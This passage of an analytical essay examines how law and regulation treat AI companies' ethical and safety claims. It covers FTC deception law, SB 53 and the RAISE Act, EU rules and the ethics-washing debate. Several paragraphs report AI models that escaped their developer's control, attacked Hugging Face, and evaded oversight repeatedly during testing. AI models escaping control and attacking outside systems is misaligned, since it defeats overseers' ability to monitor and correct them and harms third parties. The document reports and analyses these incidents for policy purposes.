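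The accord doesn't settle who is qualified to do either job. The chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's treatment of auditors a giant loophole and asks who audits them. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule that companies must use accredited firms. The question is still a good one, since six companies could hire six auditors who mean quite different things by "safe". Accreditation may not be enough either, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

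The Illinois audit is stronger in several ways, particularly because a government official can act on a violation. But the $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must have the audit. The fine might matter less than the publicity or the risk that a customer or investor would read the results.

A company also writes the safety framework it must follow. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework has to cover subjects such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. Annual audits could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because an auditor has little to measure if a company promises only to keep risks "acceptable". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already complain that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Illinois's enforcers will have to decide how vague a framework can be and still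 comply with the law.

The six signatories could answer most of the questions about the accord without waiting for legislation. When they hire their auditors, they could publish each auditor's name and terms of engagement, including what records the auditor can demand and whether the company can edit the findings. They could also set a date for the first results and say what they would do if an auditor found a model already on sale was unsafe.

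## When a misleading ethical claim breaks the law

An auditor who finds that a company's ethical claim is false can usually only report it. Courts and regulators can make the company withdraw the claim and sometimes pay a penalty. This is much easier when the claim is definite, so a company that makes only vague claims faces little legal risk.

### The American test for deception

The main US test for deceptive advertising comes from a policy statement by the FTC (1983), the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law. Advertising is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

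1. It contains a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims, and for claims that significantly involve health or safety.

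The FTC judges an advertisement as a whole, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A vendor therefore could not defend the label "human-centred AI" by choosing a meaning that fits its product if reasonable buyers understood the label in a way that was false.

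The main defence is puffery, promotional language that courts treat as too vague for anyone to rely on. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But it rejected this defence when a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", ruling that the phrase, alongside other gross exaggerations, would help convince buyers that the antenna was better than others. Sellers are also usually safe from liability when they state an honest opinion.

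Suppose that an AI company advertises with one of these sentences:

> We build AI responsibly.

> An independent board reviews every model before release.

The second sentence is an express claim, so the FTC would presume it was material. Releasing even one model without a review would make the claim false, and the company's records should show whether that had happened. The company could argue about what "independent" means, but that argument would be weak if the board consisted of its own managers.

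No single record would prove the first sentence false. The company could call it an opinion, or a slogan that nobody takes seriously. A regulator would have a stronger case if the slogan appeared beside a badge and a row of test results, because the whole page might then imply that somebody had checked the product. An email in which the chief executive admitted that the company tested nothing would also help, since the law does not protect opinions the speaker doesn't hold.

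The usual justification for the puffery rule is that people ignore vague praise. Tushnet (2019) points out in *Rebecca Tushnet, Harvard Law School, On Puffery* that this fits badly with the rest of advertising law, which doesn't require everyone to be fooled. She argues that almost any court would act if an advertisement deceived 25% of consumers after subtracting a control group. Suppose that 40% of people who see "responsible AI" on hiring software believe an outsider has tested it, compared with 15% of those who see the advertisement without the phrase. That 25-point difference would make the phrase deceptive by her standard if no outsider had tested the software. The experiments on AI labels measured trust rather than beliefs of this kind, but they give some reason to doubt that people ignore such words.

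Current law gives a company's lawyers good reason to prefer vague claims to specific ones. If two companies each release one model in ten without a review, only the one that promised to review every model is easy to sue. Even a careful company might miss a review by accident, so it is also safer saying only that it releases models "responsibly". Its customers then aren't told whether it intends to review every model.

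### False claims about technology

The best-known enforcement actions over AI claims concern what a product does. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely said its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings. The SEC could judge Delphia's claim by checking whether its software used the data, without deciding what responsible investing requires.

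Courts have also refused to excuse some technical claims as hype. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling that a company can be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a New York judge let part of an investor case against the health company CVS continue, on the basis that it had told "half-truths" about the effects of its AI use. A half-truth misleads because of what it leaves out. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can sue over half-truths under the main rule against securities fraud, but not over pure silence.

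Precise wording can make a statement legally riskier. In a 2025 case that Law360 (2026) discusses, investors objected to several statements that all meant essentially that a vehicle could drive without human input. The court let them proceed over the versions that used technical terms but not over the plain-English ones. Law360 attributes this to judges' reluctance to dismiss a claim early when they lack the expertise to evaluate the terms in it. The investors may still lose, but defending the case is expensive. A company might conclude that it is safer to call its software "fair" than to publish an impact ratio.

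### Suits over ethics and safety

The FTC has acted against at least one claim that was both technical and ethical. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The company settled, and the FTC's order bars it from making such claims without reliable tests to support them. "No bias" is much easier to challenge than "responsible" because a tester can compare the software's error rates for men and women.

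General statements about ethics have been a much weaker basis for lawsuits. Hewlett-Packard promoted its code of ethics after a spying scandal in 2006. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its standards, and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2017, reasoning that a code of ethics describes what a company aspires to and doesn't imply that everybody follows it. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a list of AI principles.

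Some recent suits against AI companies allege deception alongside other wrongs, so even a successful suit may not settle whether a safety claim was misleading. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, a mother who blamed Character.AI for her son's death alleged negligence, product defects and a breach of Florida's law on deceptive practices. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI later settled with families who had sued it, so no trial tested its statements. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and a law firm for the plaintiffs made a new and rather vague safety claim, praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens".

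In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports ten charges, including four of deceptive and unfair practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT causes to children and adults.

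California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, depends more directly on what the company said about safety. It follows the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

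If OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests, as the state alleges, that delay is strong evidence against the company. An assurance of "appropriate safeguards" would be easier to defend, because OpenAI could say the safeguards seemed appropriate at the time. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the suit singles OpenAI out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI's assurances were untrue.

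The court has not yet ruled on any of this. California also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and that claim could succeed even if every statement the company made was accurate. So could another November suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four non-profits ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. That law covers unlawful and unfair conduct as well as deception, and the complaint opens with AI agents that escaped human control rather than with anything the companies advertised.

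Unlike a journalist, a state can demand documents. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state served OpenAI with a formal demand for information in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has otherwise sent mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

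### How two states turn a framework into a duty

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, rather than waiting for a company to make a claim and then testing whether it misled anyone. The statutes are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the RAISE Act, whose final terms come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

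Both cover "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must have a framework. It must address ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does then, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model, including a summary of the risks it assessed.

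| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" the ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
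| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the fine | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who manage these risks | None in the Act |

A large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework. Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban doesn't cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Unlike the FTC, a state enforcing this ban doesn't have to consider whether the statement would have affected what consumers bought.

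The laws don't stop a company from weakening its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, but the company doesn't need anyone to accept the justification. If a framework included a promise to pause, the laws would make it binding only while it remained in the text, and the company could still withdraw it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Vague wording can protect a company here too, because the company can interpret its own rule when it has to apply it. In February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without the special safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. The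 Midas Project could not seek a fine itself, because SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to do so.

The fines are also small. If California caught one false statement in ten, a company's expected fine would be at most $100,000 per false statement, which by the logic of costly signalling would deter few firms of this size. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts. Illinois will require such audits from 2028.

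Both laws leave out most of what companies mean by "responsible AI". A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Software that wrongly rejected a million job applicants would not meet this definition. Smaller frontier developers must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but both laws fine only large ones. New York also exempts universities' academic research.

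California said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury or fits another of the law's narrow categories. The ban on misleading statements is broader in this respect, because a company could break it by misdescribing how it manages catastrophic risk even if nobody was hurt.

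### The EU's rule on green claims

European Union Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, restricts vague environmental claims by adding several practices to the list that EU law always treats as unfair to consumers. A company may not call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" unless it can show recognised excellent environmental performance, for example by meeting the standard for the EU's official ecolabel. It may not display a sustainability label unless a public authority established the label or the label is based on an independent certification scheme. The scheme must be open to all companies that meet its requirements, use independent monitors, and be able to withdraw the label from companies that break its rules.

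The rule on labels probably covers some "ethical AI" seals. It applies to voluntary marks that promote a product or business by its environmental or social characteristics, and the directive's preamble lists respect for human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments as examples of social characteristics. A seal used to promise that software treats everyone fairly seems to fit, but it is more doubtful that the rule covers one used to promise only that a model is accurate or secure. The rule has applied for only about ten weeks, so courts have had little time to decide such cases.

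The ban on generic claims, by contrast, covers only environmental claims. A company can therefore still write "we build AI responsibly" on its website, though EU law separately prohibits misleading claims about a product's social characteristics. These rules also protect only consumers. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions to the public would have to comply, but one that sells hiring software to employers would not, even though its software affects thousands of job seekers.

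A legislature that wanted to extend the ban to ethical claims would have trouble copying the test of excellent performance. Experts can agree on a measure of energy use or emissions and compare products, but responsible AI has no comparable standard. If legislators accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof, companies could advertise their AI as ethical because their procedures had been certified.

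Another part of the directive would be easier to adapt. A claim is not generic if the company specifies it clearly and prominently in the same place. A manufacturer can't call its packaging "climate friendly" without explanation, but it can say that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources. A vendor could use "responsible AI" if it stated beside the term what it tests, how often, and who can stop a release. Regulators would not have to define responsibility, but they would still have to reject irrelevant explanations, such as a vendor citing its office recycling to justify calling its hiring software responsible.

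In the United States, such a rule would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which gives some protection to advertising that isn't misleading. Legislators would want evidence that the slogan gives people false beliefs, and running the survey for Tushnet's 25% test could supply it.

### Would companies fall silent?

Companies might respond to stricter rules by saying nothing about ethics. Some already keep quiet about their climate targets. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 companies by the climate consultancy South Pole, about a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey came before the directive, so it can't show the directive's effect, but it suggests that even companies with something to report may prefer silence. If AI companies did the same, staff and journalists could no longer quote their promises against them.

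How much that matters depends on which statements companies delete. Applicants would lose no information if the hiring company deleted "people are at the heart of every decision", but they would lose a good deal if it deleted a promise to test every release for bias. American law puts more pressure on specific promises than on slogans, because specific promises are easier to prove false. Requiring companies to explain their slogans would shift some of that pressure onto the slogans. Legislators could also protect specific promises by treating a company leniently if it kept good records and promptly corrected an honest mistake. The good-faith exception in SB 53 partly does this.

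A duty to publish goes further, because companies can't comply by saying nothing. Large frontier developers, for example, can't avoid SB 53 by taking down their frameworks. Legislators could give vendors of hiring software a narrower duty, such as publishing how often each release rejects applicants of different ages, sexes and races. They would have to apply it to every vendor above a certain size, and not let vendors decide whether it covers them, as New York City let employers do.

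## The argument that ethics talk delays regulation

A legislature could require every vendor of hiring software to publish how often its product rejects older applicants, but few legislatures have done anything like this. Some critics think one reason is that companies promote ethical principles and debates, partly to delay laws. If they are right, even a promise that a company keeps could do harm by taking the place of a rule that would bind every firm.

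### The argument and its three main versions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies prefer voluntary rules to binding ones.
2. Ethics debates use up time and people that law-making needs.
3. The guidelines that come out of these debates bind nobody.
4. Ethics talk therefore protects companies from law.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that legislators would have acted sooner or more strictly if there had been less talk about ethics.

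Wagner mainly blames policymakers and calls ethics the new "industry self-regulation". His example is the European Commission, which in 2018 was planning to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission didn't simply call for people to apply it to digital technology. The Commission also threatened stricter regulation without saying what would trigger it. Wagner concludes that the rights in the guidelines would become enforceable only after companies had violated them often and publicly.

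The philosopher Thomas Metzinger puts more blame on companies. In slides for a European Parliament panel, he defined ethics-washing as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). This is narrower than the usual definition because it covers only talk intended to influence regulation. A company that lied about its bias tests just to win customers would not be ethics-washing by this definition.

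Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, extended the charge to universities in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame argues that Silicon Valley promoted "ethical AI" as a lobbying strategy and enlisted academics to make it look legitimate. Ochigame distinguishes three ways to treat a technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that don't threaten profits much, or restrict or ban it. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Large companies may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford compliance staff more easily than smaller rivals.

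Ochigame's distinction makes the first premise more accurate. Companies tend to resist rules that would keep a profitable product off the market, but they don't always prefer voluntary rules. The four city bans also count against the conclusion, because they passed while companies were publishing principles and paying for research on fairness.

### The EU's expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines first and then recommend policies and investments, including any new laws.

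According to Metzinger's slides, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four members were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, included trade associations and counted 26 industry representatives, half the group. The software company SAP was linked to the group through an employee, a trade association it belonged to, and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. No member was an academic expert on data protection.

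Outsiders could not check the members for conflicts of interest. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because these contained personal data. The article notes that Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with a member in the group, also receives money from technology companies. Two of its staff still criticised the group in Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, complaining that the imbalance had given industry too much influence and calling on the Commission to set limits in law.

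The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete "red lines" and "non-negotiable" throughout the document. WIRED's *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2019) reports that the draft published in December 2018 presented these uses as examples of "critical concerns".

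Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl ran DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. She told WIRED that the group's work had been balanced.

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, gives the most detailed defence of it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She points out that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but all of them, including Metzinger, signed. She also quotes a passage stating that some rights are absolute and that a system should not go ahead if it requires an ethically unacceptable trade-off.

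That passage sets a kind of limit, although the guidelines are voluntary and a developer would decide for itself when it had reached the limit. The consensus rule is a weaker defence. It stops any faction from adding a red line that others oppose, but it also makes red lines easy to remove, which benefits people who want fewer limits, however many seats they have.

Academics, as well as industry, pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in, and it was reduced to a footnote. Smuha says that members' views on long-term risks often did not follow the division between industry, universities and civil society.

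When the Commission published the guidelines in April 2019, Metzinger attacked them in a newspaper article, *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and described the ethics debate as decoration for a large investment strategy. But he also called the result "the best in the world on the subject" and wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable. These views are consistent, because a text can be the best available and still be much weaker than it would have been without lobbying.

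The best evidence for the second premise comes from Klöver and Fanta, who report that in November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of new laws because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. The same people had both tasks, and work on the guidelines displaced work on laws for at least five months. But according to Smuha, the recommendations were due before the summer of 2019, and the group published them on 26 June. The suspension may have left the group less time to discuss laws, but it does not seem to have delayed the recommendations by more than a few days.

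### From guidelines to bans

In those recommendations, the same group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory checks on AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days.

In that time she published a White Paper, a document that sets out options for a law. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, responded in Tagesspiegel Background with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They praised the White Paper's plan to check risky systems before sale but complained that the Commission had largely ignored the expert group and hadn't waited for its final results. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Their complaint is hard to reconcile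 with the second premise, because if the Commission wrote its plans for a law without waiting for the ethicists, the ethicists were not delaying it.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. Only some of the uses on Metzinger and Bergmann's list are among them:

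| Use on the 2018 list | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Banned for live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | Allowed, but people must normally be able to learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act exempts military uses |

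The EU ran one of the most elaborate official ethics exercises and then passed the AI Act, which the Commission calls the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere. This refutes the strongest version of the argument, that ethics talk prevents regulation altogether. But it doesn't show that the exercise helped bring about the law, because a government that already wants to regulate may well run an ethics exercise too.

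Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, argue that the European Commission's ethics guidelines helped bring about regulation, and that their vagueness was useful. They treat "trustworthy AI" as an "empty signifier", a term left open enough for groups with conflicting aims to unite behind it. Lawyers, ethicists and companies could all support trustworthy AI while disagreeing about what it required, which gave the Commission a coalition for regulation. Stamboliev and Christiaens call the guidelines the "political forerunner" of the later laws. But they also find that the guidelines put industry's demands above ethical ones, so ethicists must either approve what industry wants or openly oppose it.

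A weaker version of the argument, that ethics talk delays regulation, is harder to test. Almost six years passed between the ethics guidelines and the AI Act's first bans, but more than half of that time was spent negotiating the Act and giving companies a short period to prepare. The Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, while the EU's data-protection law, which didn't follow a similar ethics exercise, took over four. At most, the guidelines could explain part of the two years before the Commission proposed the Act, and by then the expert group had already recommended exploring binding rules.

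### The postponement of 2026

The Act's bans are in force, but many of its other duties are not. The duties that matter most to job applicants apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts CVs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as some machinery, the start date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

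The official reason was that technical standards were not ready. These standards set out in detail how companies can meet the Act's requirements, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Commission requested the standards in 2023. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management.

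In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in a public letter, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. Airbus had been represented in the expert group. It is unclear how much the letter influenced the EU, since missing standards would have been a problem without it. But the companies based their case on competitiveness and complexity, and it did not depend on an ethics debate.

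Some critics of the postponement do not want stricter rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU only gave itself more time instead of correcting this. The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding the ninth ban, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

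The postponement supports the first premise more than the second. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) reports that large technology companies had earlier lobbied for the right to assess their own high-risk systems. Companies tried to weaken or delay the binding law even when it was certain to come. The high-risk duties will not apply to vendors of hiring software until December 2027. Until then, the Commission invites companies to join its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for meeting the Act's key obligations early. Ethics pledges didn't cause this delay, but a vendor could use one to reassure customers while it lasts.

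### Who pays for ethics research

Companies can also influence the debate by funding the people who study it. Parviainen gives several examples in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*. Google gave Oxford University at least £17 million in the 2010s, mostly for technical research but partly for AI ethics. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. In 2023, a company could sponsor the main academic conference on fairness and accountability for $75,000, and the organisers would display its logo and thank it in their opening and closing remarks.

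Sponsoring a conference costs a company little compared with regulation. Suppose a law would cost a company $2 million a year. A 16-month delay would save it about $2.7 million, so a $75,000 sponsorship would pay for itself if it had a 3% chance of causing that delay. This shows only that companies have a motive to delay regulation this way. They may also sponsor a conference to recruit its speakers.

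*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. It examined the CVs of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. Of the 83 who worked on AI and whose funding could be traced, 58% had received money from a large technology company. The proportion was the same among 33 who worked on AI ethics, and 32 of those 33 had some financial tie, counting past jobs and internships.

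The matching percentages suggest that companies were funding AI research in general rather than singling out ethics. That hardly removes the conflict of interest, because research on whether a product should exist can harm its maker more than research on how to speed it up. But the figures cover only computer scientists at four elite universities, and financial ties don't show what a researcher went on to write.

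The Technical University of Munich accepted $7.5 million from Facebook in 2019 to found a centre for AI ethics. Metzinger said the university had damaged its reputation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook and that outcomes matter more than a company's motives. Lütge is right that a bad motive doesn't make research worthless. However, the most important outcome may be that nobody at the centre asks a particular question, and outsiders can't easily observe that.

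Metzinger supports ethics research, and proposed that the EU spend an eighth of its AI investment on a European ethics hub and a network of universities. If ethics debates delayed law simply by using up time and people, that spending would add to the delay. He objects instead to debates that industry controls, which is a more defensible position than the second premise.

### What insiders saw

Ochigame gives the most detailed first-hand account of such control. Ochigame worked for 14 months in a research group led by Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, who helped run a $27 million fund for work on AI ethics. Ochigame left in August 2019, after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

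The Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded in 2016. In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a statement about a California bill. The bill would end cash bail but expand the use of software that scores the risk of releasing people before trial. Ochigame and colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not adopt such software at all. The Partnership's draft treated bias mainly as a technical problem that developers could solve with better data.

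Ochigame and three colleagues objected and urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito agreed with some of their criticism and told a financier in a private message that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in. The final statement did acknowledge that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention.

Ochigame quotes messages written at the time, which are stronger evidence than a general suspicion about funding. They show an industry group favouring adjustments to a technology that some of its academic members wanted to reject. Profit may not fully explain this, since Ochigame says that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold software for pretrial decisions. The companies may have worried about setting a precedent for facial recognition, which has a much larger market. The Partnership was trying to influence an existing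 bill, which can make a law milder without delaying it.

More recent accounts suggest that some projects use ethicists mainly to get approval or funding. Herzog and colleagues give an example, based on a real case, of an assistant professor, "Sarah", who refused to be the ethics adviser for a digital surveillance project because the project conflicted with legal and human-rights norms. A few months later, she learned that the project had won its grant with an application that listed her as its ethics adviser. She complained to the funding agency but got no reply. In a comment on the article, Paula Boddington recalls taking an ethics job on an EU-funded genomics project almost 20 years ago and finding that there was almost nothing for her to do. She believes the post existed because it improved the project's chances of funding.

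Both cases are good evidence of ethics-washing, but neither involves a delayed law. If anything, they show how a legal or administrative requirement can produce empty ethics work. When a funding agency requires every project to have an ethicist but doesn't check what the ethicist does, applicants have a reason to list one in name only.

### Is AI ethics useless?

Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) makes the broadest attack. He argues that ethical principles are meaningless because people can't agree on how to apply them, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. He also thinks they do harm by diverting money and people from more effective work. He would prefer more attention to auditing and to wider systems of oppression.

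Munn's first three criticisms are often correct, but the claim that ethics work diverts money and people depends on where they would otherwise have gone. If Facebook had not given $7.5 million to an ethics centre in Munich, it would probably not have spent the money on enforcing data-protection law. Members of the EU's expert group, by contrast, could have spent their meetings on legislation. Even the auditing that Munn prefers needs ethical judgement, because somebody has to decide which differences in rejection rates are unfair.

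Bietti calls the wholesale dismissal of ethics "ethics bashing". She accepts that companies use ethics to support deregulation, but objects when critics reduce moral philosophy to a public-relations tool or an ethics board. She sees ethics as inquiry into what people should do, including whether self-regulation is good enough. Wagner and Metzinger engage in this inquiry themselves when they argue that some limits on AI should be binding. Bietti's reply defends ethics as inquiry, but it does little to defend a company's ethics programme, because the company can fund the inquiry and ignore its conclusions.

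Van Maanen responds that data ethics should become more political. He wants ethicists to focus less on drawing up principles and more on who holds power and whose interests a technology serves. Companies would find it harder to use such work for show, but they might also be less willing to fund it, so it would probably need public money.

To settle the dispute, Astrid Schomäcker and colleagues argue that people should ask which type of AI ethics is useful for which purpose, according to the University of Bayreuth's summary in *AI Ethics Under Scrutiny* (2026). They identify three aims: producing knowledge about moral and social questions, communicating it, and applying it. Ethicists pursue these aims in research, education, the development of AI systems, and governance. Evidence that company guidelines rarely affect products therefore has little bearing on whether university courses are worthwhile.

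Schomäcker and colleagues' correction to Munn is sensible, although their category of governance includes legislation as well as ethics boards and guidelines. If laws count as AI ethics, ethics can hardly be an obstacle to law, but a company may still prefer an ethics board to a statute. Schomäcker and colleagues also argue that ethics committees can often respond to new technology faster than legislators. This speed helps when a committee's advice fills a legal gap for a year or two, but it becomes a problem if legislators decide that a law is no longer needed.

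### Which premises survive

The first premise holds in Ochigame's version, because companies have repeatedly worked to keep binding rules mild or postpone them. The third is true of most guidelines when they first appear, but that can change. The EU turned part of its group's work into law, and some US states now fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks.

The second premise is much weaker. Ethics work did interrupt the European group's discussion of law, but there is no good evidence that it delayed the AI Act. The European and Californian cases are better evidence that a debate about ethics gives companies an early chance to remove the strictest options from consideration. A legislature can restore them, as the EU did with social scoring, but it is less likely to do so if the experts it relies on have stopped calling for a ban.

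To look for signs that a company is using ethics talk to delay regulation, outsiders can compare its principles with its lobbying. Suppose a company that sells hiring software endorses fairness, and a city then proposes that every vendor publish its rejection rates by age. The company may have a good reason to oppose the proposal, such as a badly chosen metric, but it should then be able to say which binding rule it would accept instead. If it opposes every law that would require fairness, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it values the principle partly as a substitute for law.

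## A test for ethical claims, applied to three cases

Comparing a company's principles with its lobbying only works for companies that lobby. An outsider can ask seven more general questions about any ethical claim, whether it appears in a slogan, a code of conduct or a government rule. None of the critics discussed so far proposes this exact list, which combines Bovens's definition of accountability, Wagner's criteria, the theory of costly signals and the history of pledges that companies later withdrew. Biddle and colleagues' questions examine ethics offices in more depth, but these seven also cover claims made without an ethics office.

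### The seven questions

1. Who is bound? If a promise belongs to "the company" in general, every manager can assume that somebody else will keep it. The answer should also cover which products the promise applies to.
2. To what observable act? Without one, no conduct could break the promise, and the other questions have no clear answers.
3. What can affected people decide or refuse? Organisations often describe a survey as though it had given people power.
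4. Who checks, and with what access? A checker who sees only what the organisation has prepared may miss whatever it left out.
5. What follows a breach? If nothing does, a careless organisation can make the same promise as a careful one.
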